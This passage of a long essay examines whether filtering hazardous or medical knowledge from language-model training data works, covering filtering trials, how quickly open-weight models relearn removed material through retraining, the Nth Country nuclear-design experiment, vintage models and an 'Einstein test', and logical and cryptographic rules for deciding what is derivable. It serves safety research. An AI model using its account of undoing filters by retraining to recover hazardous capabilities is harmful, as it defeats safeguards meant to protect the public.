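A filter that removes whole documents leaves many fragments about the removed subject in other documents, which may explain why removing tokens does so much more. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019. Some of those documents contained occasional French sentences, and the model accidentally learned basic French from them. The gap between 30 and 7,000 suggests that such fragments matter a great deal, and that a model that seems to have inferred a removed subject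 may have learned about it from them.

The slowdown is a rough estimate of how much computing it takes to derive medicine from the biology and chemistry that remained. It was large and growing. If medicine followed easily from what remained, larger models would have rebuilt it during training, and the slowdown would have been small. But the estimate covers only computing used in training, and a model can also use computing to work on a question after someone asks it. The estimate is also an average over medical articles, so it can't apply both to sentences that follow from general knowledge and to sentences that report what happened to 40 patients in one hospital. And it describes one way of training, so a better method might need less computing.

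On questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing. When answering health questions in their own words, the models trained without medical tokens were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Yet the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. They had more trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which requires no medical knowledge.

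### Teaching the material again

Another way to measure what a model lacks is to train it on the removed material and see how quickly it learns. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject, in up to 10,000 steps. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models saw in pretraining, but it is as much text as several thousand novels.

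*DETER* (2026) reports a very different figure for medicine. Its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of one novel, to match the loss of an unfiltered model. Part of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. A model can lower its loss on medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style from a few dozen examples, but that doesn't enable it to answer exam questions about particular facts. Its loss can therefore recover long before it relearns the facts.

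Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. So as models grew, filtering became more effective by one measure but easier to undo by another. Both can be true because a larger model learns more from each example, which helps it only when someone supplies the examples. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the slow relearning in O'Brien and colleagues' models shows that information is missing.

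Relearning tests provide little evidence about derivability, because the model reads the removed facts again and doesn't have to derive them. At most, quick relearning suggests that the model already had most of the background and needed the new text only to fill small gaps.

### The dispute over narrow filters

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on social media why the company had decided against relying on filtering training data for the most hazardous parts of chemistry and biology. Removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do in these fields, and removing more gave mixed results. He wrote that more research might have led to progress, but that Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that its models would become much less useful to scientists. He expected the problem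 to get worse as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, welcomed the account but wanted to see the evidence. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how carefully it had built its filters, and whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. His group found that adding extra general biology made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Its models dropped close to the level of guessing on the hazardous questions without getting noticeably worse at college-level biology. He suggested that a company still worried about the effect on scientists could train a second version on the removed material and give it only to registered users.

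The two may disagree less than it seems. "Relatively small" is a fair description of a fall from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which Chen and colleagues had presented as a success a few months earlier. O'Brien's filter was also fairly broad, removing about one document in twelve, including a lot of harmless biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds the same divide in the literature, where filtering out whole fields of science or engineering has produced lasting gaps but filtering out niche topics has not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

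Narrow filtering has had the weakest results, which casts some doubt on the rule of removing only what doesn't follow from general science. But none of these groups chose what to remove based on what the model could work out. A narrow filter will do little if it deletes facts the model can derive, or if it deletes facts the model can't derive but leaves traces of them elsewhere in the data. The trials don't show which of these happened.

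Commenters on the exchange disagreed about whether language models can infer facts removed from their training data. One thought it plausible that better models can work out the missing parts from what they know, so that filtering matters less as models improve. Another replied that there was seemingly no evidence for this, and suspected that Anthropic had turned to cheaper methods without finding out. A third objected that a good argument is evidence too. A fourth argued that people worked out every existing technology once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do it again from first principles.

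That last argument leaves out experiments. The people who worked out those technologies had laboratories, which a model with only text lacks. The request for evidence was also reasonable. One commenter estimates that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, so a company could afford to run such comparisons and publish them.

Companies rarely publish details of how they filter training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous material out of the training data of its open-weight model, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. But O'Brien and colleagues noted that no developer that reported such filtering had described its methods, the amount of data it removed or the effect on the model. *Open Technical Problems* lists as unsolved whether larger models need more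 extensive filtering and whether hazardous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had written that his group's paper was too optimistic about filtering for open-weight models, because users can retrain such a model or give it the missing text. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a time but would fail as models became more capable.

### What a test of long reasoning would need

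The models in the most careful trials could hardly have worked out a removed fact even if it was derivable. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, because they only needed short answers to single questions. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* found almost no two-step reasoning without written steps even at a far larger size. Chen and colleagues scored immediate answers to multiple-choice questions. These are all tests of recall. Moonshot's test involved long tasks, but the company published only total scores, which don't show whether the model rebuilt anything it had not read.

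To test this directly, researchers could delete the melting points of a few hundred compounds from the training data and keep those of thousands of similar ones. They would train one model on the reduced data and another on all of it, then test both with amounts of written reasoning ranging from none to many hours. If the first model caught up with the second as it reasoned for longer, the amount of reasoning it needed would be an estimate of how much the derivation takes. If it stopped improving before it caught up, the researchers would still have to find out whether the remaining melting points required a measurement or a better idea. They would also have to search the reduced data for copies of the deleted values and hints about them, since a single overlooked table would spoil the result.

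A model's failure to recover a removed fact is informative only if the model is good enough at reasoning, and models that good take far more computing to train than those in the published trials. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, avoid part of the filtering problem because that text can't contain discoveries made later.

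## Can science be rediscovered from earlier or open knowledge alone?

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran something like a filtering trial on people. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, kept secret documents away from them, and asked them to work out how to design a nuclear weapon, one of the country's most closely guarded secrets.

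### The Nth Country Experiment

By then four countries had tested such weapons, and American analysts wondered how hard it would be for the next one, the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US government records, has reconstructed how the laboratory tried to find out. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work in spring 1964 on one-year appointments, but a year was too short. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory, and the other two finished in spring 1967. They worked part-time, for a total of about three person-years.

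The rules fixed all three parameters of the reasoner:

- *K* was a doctorate in physics, no background in weapons, and anything in the open literature. The participants had to avoid all contact with classified material.
- *C* was about three person-years of thought, plus time on the laboratory's computers.
- *E* worked largely by post. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the participants described any test they wanted in writing, and anonymous weapon designers calculated the result and sent it back.

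This gave the participants an advantage over a real country, which would have to build the equipment and run the tests itself. It also risked leaks, because the people who calculated the results knew the secret. The laboratory therefore allowed its supervising committee to communicate with the participants only in writing. James Frank, who edited the final report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

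The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design, and the State Department called the participants' design workable in a notice. But the US government has withheld most of the evidence. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) pointed out that the published fragments of the laboratory's review are sceptical. The reviewers had better computer programs, got different figures, and thought the participants were too confident in one prediction. Wellerstein concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the design would have worked.

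Records released since then show that Frank told official audiences the experiment was a success. They clarify the laboratory's opinion, but the calculations behind it are still secret. The dispute is partly about the confidence level *p* in the definition of derivability. The participants thought their design credible without a real test, whereas Wellerstein argues that weapon states got their confidence from a long history of testing.

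Frank also told one audience that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and he ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. So even if we accept the verdict, it applies to strong reasoners with several years to work on the problem.

### Knowing that it can be done

Unlike the scientists who first solved the problem in the 1940s, the participants started out, in the words of their own report, "knowing that a bomb could be built". Dobson later called this their big advantage.

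Chess players who read "White to play and mate in three" above a diagram often find a move that they would miss in a game. The caption contains very little information, but the solver learns from it that the search is worth continuing and that any line without a mate in three is wrong.

Filtering the training data can hardly remove this advantage. Even if a developer deleted every technical document on a subject, the model would still learn from newspapers and history books that somebody had succeeded.

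The open literature may also have helped the participants because it came from a world in which other people already knew the answer. Their report has a section on possible leaks they noticed, both at the laboratory and in print, but the government has blacked out the details. A filtered corpus has the same weakness, since its remaining documents also come from a world where the removed facts are known. The experiment therefore shows what three physicists could rebuild from the open knowledge of the 1960s, not what they could have derived from the physics of 1940. To test derivation from the earlier physics, we need a reasoner who has read nothing written after the discovery.

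### The Einstein test

A developer can train a language model on old text alone, without the later knowledge that every living physicist has. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence, according to the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?").

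That May, five researchers published a more detailed procedure called the "Einstein Test". A committee picks a past breakthrough and assembles everything scientists knew before it. The organisers tell the system which problems were puzzling people at the time, without pointing to the clues that later turned out to matter. Human experts act as its research assistants and supply the result of any experiment that was possible in that period. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to the historical one or better.

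This is close to the arrangement at Livermore, where the document collection sets *K* and the assistants set *E*. The researchers left the limits on time and computing for later, so *C* has not been set. Until it is, a system that needs a year on a million chips would get the same mark as one that needs an afternoon.

General relativity is a good test of reasoning because Einstein needed no new experiment to find it. Many other discoveries required new experiments. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished, which no theory of the time had predicted. A model that fails to predict this from text written up to 1910 has probably not made a mistake.

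The cutoff date matters as much as the choice of discovery. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), the DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy retraces Einstein's path to general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. From this he developed the *equivalence principle*, that nobody inside a small closed box can tell the pull of gravity from steady acceleration. In 1912 and 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the mathematics he needed, the geometry of curved spaces, and came very close to the final equations. They rejected their candidate because they wrongly believed it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein corrected this error only in November 1915.

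Hassabis's 1911 cutoff falls between the first and second of these steps. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, so a complete library from 1911 would contain it, and the model would have to work out only the rest. A model with a 1900 cutoff would also have to work out the principle itself and special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

### Three vintage models

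Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt. He trained GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from his project Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to 张, Hla described to the model observations physicists could already make at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For general relativity, he also supplied a version of Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

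The model occasionally produced something interesting, such as the suggestion that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. But it didn't build on the suggestion, and most of its answers imitated old physics writing without showing any grasp of how the phenomena were related. The remark about pulses may not even have been a lucky guess, since nineteenth-century books often discussed Newton's theory that light consists of particles.

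The largest of the three models is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Its developers want to find out whether models like it can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. They have not reported results on this question.

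Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on this old text can learn to program, a skill that nobody described in 1930. Each prompt contained a few short Python programs and a new task, which the models could attempt 100 times. They did far worse than models trained on the modern web, though results improved slowly as the models got larger. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has some understanding of inverse functions.

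Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) developed TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. They concentrated on keeping later knowledge out and did not try to make the model rediscover anything. They compared it with the other two models by asking each about historical events and giving each multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They counted an answer about an event as correct if it contained true information that was not in the question, even if the model got the year wrong.

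| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff | Correct on the easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing gives about 25 percent on the science questions. Qwen3-4B, a modern model not much larger than GPT-1900, got 77.4 percent.

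### Later knowledge in old books

The answers about events after the cutoff should all be wrong, but a few are right. Later knowledge can get into an old corpus when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when an old text comes with a modern introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that the newest software for turning scanned pages into text is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, so they used older software that makes more errors. In their experiments, a model trained on such text got only 30 percent of the benefit it would have got from human transcriptions, or 70 percent after simple cleaning.

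An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The full model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that had started before 1913. The library catalogue gave the year each series began, so the filter let in volumes published decades later. This error is especially bad for a rediscovery test because many scientific journals are series of this sort. A journal founded in 1850 could bring in the papers the model is supposed to do without.

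Post-training can also introduce later knowledge, because developers usually teach a model to converse with the help of a modern one. Hla used answers written by modern models. Levine and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude judge talkie's answers, and after this training one version answered in bulleted lists. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a few words such as "the" and "this".

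Leakage is hard to measure because a correct answer about the future can come from either leakage or good inference. Historical events help to separate the two. Nobody could have derived the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from books written before 1913, so a model that describes it correctly was almost certainly trained on text about it. A correct description of light quanta, however, could come from either such text or inference.

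The low figures in the table don't prove that the corpora are free of leaks, either. TypewriterLM answered correctly on only a fifth of the events before its cutoff, although its corpus presumably covers most of them. If it recalls so little of the pre-cutoff material it was trained on, it will also miss most of what has leaked. A more capable model would recall more of the leaked material, so leakage becomes a bigger problem just as models become good enough for the test to be interesting. Luo and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse with scale.

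### Hints in the question

Someone who knows the answer also finds it hard to ask the question without revealing part of the answer. Hla's prompt about the lift contained the idea that Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. If GPT-1900 had then produced general relativity, that would have shown it could complete the derivation, but not that it could start one. The model failed even with this hint, which makes the failure more informative.

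Even a neutral question contains a hint. By 1911 there were many things physicists could not explain, and most physicists did not think gravity was the most urgent. A model asked for a new theory of gravity knows where to look and, like Dobson, knows that there is something to find. In a stricter test, the organisers could mix real puzzles with others that led nowhere and record which ones the model pursues. They would also have to prepare the prompts without knowing which discovery the test is about, much as Livermore kept its experts out of the room.

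### How much a small model's failure shows

Vintage models are tiny by current standards. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 230 times as many parameters as talkie. On the harder half of the school science questions, where guessing gives about 25 percent, TypewriterLM got 27.9 percent. Some of this is due to the questions' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test about everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. But a model that can barely answer school science questions had no chance of finding general relativity, so we learn almost nothing from its failure about what a capable reasoner could do with the same books.

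Making these models much larger is difficult because the amount of text written before 1931 is limited. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of this text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That would be a big improvement on talkie but still far behind the models of 2026.

It would be much easier to tell a leading model to ignore everything after 1911. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 a cutoff date at or before a historical event and asked whether the event had ever happened. The model correctly answered "no" 72 percent of the time. Their best prompt, which had the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it, raised this to about 90 percent.

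The models did worse when a later event affected the answer only indirectly. On such questions GPT-4o gave the right answer for its supposed date about half the time, and only a quarter of the time when the prompt told it to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. The results for gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, so this may not happen to every model. But it is a serious problem for an Einstein test, which needs a great deal of reasoning. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a review of historical models, also concludes that telling a model to answer as if from an earlier date does not reliably remove later knowledge.

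In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues change the question instead of the model. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask a modern model to solve them. This makes it harder for the model to look up the answer by name, but the discovery is still in *K*, and a model that recognises the puzzle can recite the solution in new words.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

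Since no one can yet run the Einstein test on a capable model, some researchers have tried to settle the matter by argument. Zahavy holds that current language models could not have invented general relativity, even with everything Einstein knew. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, with experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Logic leads from the axioms down to testable consequences, but not from experience up to the axioms. Einstein wrote that a scientist has to make an intuitive jump to reach them.

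Zahavy then goes through the three kinds of inference:

- *Induction* could not have produced the theory, because there was hardly any error to learn from. Newton's law fitted almost every observation. The known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. (The same reasoning had worked for Uranus and Neptune.) A system that looks for patterns in the data would have kept Newton's law and added the planet.
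- *Deduction* could have done much of the work, but only after someone had supplied the premises. Zahavy thinks a modern model with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the equations and Mercury's orbit, and could even catch the mistake of 1913.
- *Abduction* supplied the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined what a person in an accelerating lift would feel, noticed that it would feel just like gravity, and concluded that the two were the same. A language model has no bodily experience to imagine with, so Zahavy expects this step to need systems that can simulate a physical world and act in it.

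Critics have mostly attacked the third point. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that having a body may be just one way to make such a leap, since models can work with symbols that people have already connected to the world. It cites a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that there were other routes to general relativity. Physicists found one in the 1950s and 1960s by starting from special relativity and asking what kind of field could carry gravity. But they already knew which equations they were hoping to reach, so their success doesn't show that someone would have found this route in 1911.

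Another critic, Farmer, accepts that most scientific abduction may need a body, but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle looks like such a case. Physicists had measured the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on, and found them equal to within about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory this was a coincidence. A reasoner could ask why the two are equal without the bodily experience of standing in a lift.

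The experimental evidence doesn't settle the question. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two. A model has to reject its usual answer because that answer breaks a stated constraint, then find one that fits. Several models could do this, but the researchers supplied the constraints, while Einstein had to find his own. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debatable because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates hypotheses. Those predictions were selected, however, and none replaced the axioms of a science. Mathematics doesn't require imagining physical situations such as falling bodies, and AI systems have settled long-standing conjectures there. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026)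 still says that Zahavy's question about where new rules come from applies to mathematics too.

Zahavy is right that nobody could have inferred general relativity from the data of 1911 alone. He gives much less support for the claim that language models can't make the jump Einstein made. He tested no model, and Einstein's use of physical imagination doesn't show that every reasoner needs it. He also allows that an AI could have spotted the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and the physics of light, which was why Einstein sought a new theory.

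Zahavy's concession about deduction matters more for filtering than the jump to new axioms. A developer who removes a result from the training data but leaves its premises is relying on the model failing to deduce the result, and even Zahavy expects models to manage that kind of reasoning. A model trained on modern text also rarely has to invent the axioms of a science, because the textbooks left in the data explain them.

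### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy also cites a 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues in which a model had plenty of data. The researchers trained it on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it learned to predict the orbits well. If it had also learned why the planets move as they do, the researchers should have recovered a single law of gravity from it, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. Instead they got a different law for each solar system, and all of them were wrong.

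Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately enough to make good predictions decades before Newton found the law that explained them. The agents that explored simulated worlds of strange forces also had difficulty getting from good predictions to the right law. The orbit model had less information than Newton, who knew how things fall on Earth and had Galileo's work on motion. Data on orbits alone doesn't particularly favor a single law that also covers objects falling on Earth. Mullainathan suggests judging such systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by their predictions.

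How much this failure matters depends on which fact someone wants to recover. The model didn't find the law of gravity, but someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month doesn't need the law. A developer who deleted every statement of Newton's law from the training data but kept the astronomical tables might end up with a model that can predict the next eclipse without being able to explain it.

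## Can a filtering rule be stated without naming a reasoner?

The Livermore laboratory fixed its reasoner by hiring particular physicists, and Hassabis would fix his with a cutoff date. Developers who filter by topic don't have to specify a reasoner. The strongest filter of O'Brien and colleagues used only a list of specialist terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents. Anyone who runs the same list on the same documents will drop the same ones. A rule about what can be worked out would be just as easy to share if it didn't depend on the reasoner.

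Five harmless facts can test such rules: the product of two three-digit numbers, the prime factors of a 250-digit number, the colour of a rule 30 cell after a billion steps, the melting point of a new compound to within half a degree, and a random four-digit lock code. Under each rule, the developer keeps the facts that can be worked out and deletes the rest. The five facts stand in for material in some hazardous field, because a rule applied to every subject would also delete ordinary facts that can't be worked out, such as street addresses.

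### Deleting what does not follow from general laws

The simplest rule uses only logic. It deletes any fact that doesn't follow from the general laws of mathematics and science. But very little about particular things follows from general laws alone. Newton's laws don't give the date of the next eclipse unless someone adds the current positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. So the developer also has to allow some particular premises, such as the 250-digit number itself, the starting row of rule 30 and the structure of the compound.

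The product, the factors and the cell all follow from those premises, as does the melting point if quantum mechanics determines it, so the rule removes only the lock code. If the developer also allowed Chalmers's complete description of the physical world, the code would follow too and the rule would remove nothing. Choosing the premises means choosing *K*, and logic doesn't determine that choice. The rule also assumes that the reasoner who holds the premises has unlimited computing.

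Even with fixed premises, no general method can apply the rule. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows in first-order logic. Derivability in this logic is only *semi-decidable*. A program that tries every possible proof will eventually find one if the conclusion follows, but it may search for ever if the conclusion doesn't, so there is no general way to tell whether an unfinished search will succeed.

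The reason, in modern terms, is that first-order logic can describe computers. For any program, we can write premises that describe how it runs and a conclusion that it stops, so that the conclusion follows from the premises exactly when the program stops. A method for deciding what follows would therefore also decide which programs stop. No method can do that, because we could use it to write a program that does the opposite of whatever the method predicts for it. The same argument rules out a fast predictor of all programs.

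This makes filtering difficult because the developer wants to delete the facts that *don't* follow. A search can confirm that a fact follows and is therefore safe to keep, but no search can identify every fact that doesn't follow.

The theorem only rules out a single method that works for every case, though, and many individual cases are easy. If the premises settle a question, the developer can search for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and one search will succeed. To show that the lock code can't be derived, the developer only needs to describe two locks that obey all the same laws but have different codes. The more serious problem is that a proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to find, and the rule treats a fact with such a proof exactly like the product of two small numbers.

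### Deleting what no reasoner could infer

Under a more flexible rule, the developer deletes a fact if its remaining uncertainty, $H(f \mid K)$, is high, meaning that an unlimited reasoner who knew everything else in the training data would still be very unsure of it. This rule accounts for evidence that falls short of proof, which the logical rule ignores. The lock code has about 13.3 bits of remaining uncertainty. The other four facts have none, given the same premises as before, so the developer would again delete only the code.

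This comes closest to a rule that names no reasoner. It needs no computing budget or laboratory, and *K* can be the rest of the training data, which is the same for everyone with a copy. But the rest of the data depends on what the developer has already deleted. If one document gives the lock code and another gives it backwards, keeping both satisfies the rule, because a reasoner can derive each from the other. Deleting both also satisfies it, because neither can then be derived from the data that remains.

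The rule also needs probabilities, and an average can hide a good guess. Suppose a tenth of all owners choose 1234 and the rest choose evenly among the other codes. The average uncertainty only falls from 13.3 bits to 12.4, but anyone who tries 1234 has a one in ten chance of opening the lock. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, use a stricter measure for a different purpose. It is called *min-entropy*, and it looks only at the most likely value:

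$$H_\infty = -\log_2 \max_x \Pr(x)$$

For these owners it is 3.3 bits, the same as for a lock with ten equally likely codes. Min-entropy would suit a filter better, but someone still has to supply the probabilities based on beliefs about how people choose codes. Two unlimited reasoners with different beliefs would give different answers.

Mathematicians had a similar difficulty when they tried to define a random sequence without mentioning an observer. As Finzi and colleagues recount, one idea was that a random sequence should pass every possible statistical test. But for any sequence there is a test that only it fails, which is being different from that sequence, so no sequence passes them all. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved the problem by counting only the tests that a program can carry out, so even this very demanding definition limits who does the testing.

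A sequence that is random in this sense has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a string of coin tosses is almost certainly close to incompressible. Yet no program can compute the length of a string's shortest description. Finding a short description shows that the string isn't random, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is. A developer estimating what an unlimited reasoner could infer has the same problem here as with proofs.

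The rule fails worst on encrypted text. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can easily read it. The encrypted message and the published key together determine the original, so an unlimited reasoner could always work it out. If the training data contained a secret in both plain text and encrypted form, the developer would therefore keep the plain text on the grounds that a model could work it out anyway, even though no real model could.

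### Naming a class of reasoners

Cryptographers avoid this mistake by limiting how much computing an attacker can do, without specifying who the attacker is or what method they use. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gave the standard definition, now called *semantic security*. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if anything an attacker can compute about a message in polynomial time from its encrypted form, they could also compute in polynomial time without it.

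Earlier designs only made it hard to recover the whole message. Goldwasser and Micali objected that recovering a message might be hard in general but easy for messages of a special form, such as English sentences, and that an attacker might learn part of a message without recovering all of it. In their example of a card game played over the telephone, leaking a card's colour would spoil the game even if nobody could tell which card it was.

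A small calculation shows how partial information can leak. Suppose we raise 2 to the power of a whole number *x* and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The remainders for *x* from 1 to 10 are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. With a suitable prime of hundreds of digits in place of 11, nobody knows an efficient way to recover *x* from the remainder on an ordinary computer. But *x* is even exactly when the remainder is 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9. These are the remainders that square numbers leave, and there is a quick test for them even when the prime is huge, so anyone can find out whether *x* is even.

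Goldwasser and Micali's solution was to encrypt each bit using coin tosses, so that 0 and 1 each have a great many possible encodings. This prevents an attacker who suspects that the message is "yes" from checking by encrypting "yes" with the published key and comparing the results. If all four suits are equally likely, an attacker who sees the encrypted card can guess its suit with at most a negligible advantage over one in four. The advantage is also negligible for every other property of the card.

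They could prove this only by assuming that a problem about square numbers, closely related to factoring, is hard. They noted that complexity theory had not yet provided anything better.

Under this model, a developer following a filtering rule would delete a fact if no polynomial-time reasoner could derive it from the remaining data. The rule would apply to the factors of the 250-digit number, as far as anyone knows, and to the plain text of an encrypted secret. The definition also covers partial information, which matters because a user may need only a coarse version of a deleted fact.

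But a single fact, like the ordinary chessboard, has a fixed size, so "polynomial time" doesn't apply to it. The rule can therefore sort kinds of question, such as "what are the factors of a random *n*-digit product?", but not individual facts.

Whether the developer should keep the rule 30 cell depends on how we describe the kind of question. Running the rule for *t* steps takes about *t*<sup>2</sup> cell updates, which is polynomial in *t*, so the developer should keep the fact. But if we measure the question by the number of digits needed to write *t*, as computer scientists usually do, a billion has size 10 and each extra digit multiplies the work by 100. The work then grows exponentially, so unless someone finds a shortcut, the developer should delete the same fact. The melting point is a harder case, because nobody has agreed what the "size" of a melting-point question is or how accuracy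 should depend on it.

When cryptographers choose a key in practice, they replace "polynomial" with a number. They might require the best known attack to take around 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Such a rule can apply to a single secret, but the number is a computing budget *C*, so the rule describes a reasoner. Cryptographers can estimate the attacker's work fairly well because they designed the puzzle to be hard. The melting points of compounds weren't designed that way, and there is no comparable theory of how much work it takes to predict them.

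### Naming a reference reasoner

Another approach is to accept that a rule needs a reasoner and describe one openly, as patent law has long done. Under section 103 of the US patent statute, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious, before the filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". This person is imaginary, and courts have gradually defined what such a person knows and can do.

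- *Knowledge.* The person knows all the relevant earlier publications and products, however obscure.
- *Ability.* Courts estimate the level of skill from such things as the education of people who work in the field and the problems they usually solve.
- *Experiments.* The person can do routine ones, such as trying several temperatures to find the best.
- *Confidence.* An approach counts as obvious only if the person would have had a reasonable expectation that it would work.

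These are close to *K*, *C*, *E* and the confidence level *p*, although the law gives no number for any of them.

*KSR v. Teleflex*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2007, shows how much the description of the reasoner matters. The patent covered an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a part that doesn't move. Earlier designs had included adjustable pedals and, separately, electronic sensors. The appeals court had looked for something specific in the earlier work that would have led a designer to combine them this way, and hadn't found enough. The Supreme Court rejected that approach as too rigid. It described the skilled person as one of "ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and held that such a designer would have seen the benefit of the combination. Both courts considered the same earlier designs, but the Supreme Court assumed a more creative designer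 and therefore found the patent invalid.

The Supreme Court added that when a known problem has only a few identified and predictable solutions, it may be obvious to try them. For example, if a lock's code must be one of ten numbers, the skilled person doesn't know which one is right but can be expected to find it.

Judges also have to guard against hindsight, because an invention often seems obvious once someone has explained it. One safeguard is to check whether other people wanted a solution for years and failed to find it, in which case it probably wasn't obvious. Developers who judge whether a fact could be worked out have the same problem, since they have usually just read the fact. For a fact that scientists discovered long ago, they could look up how long people searched for it and what led them to it.

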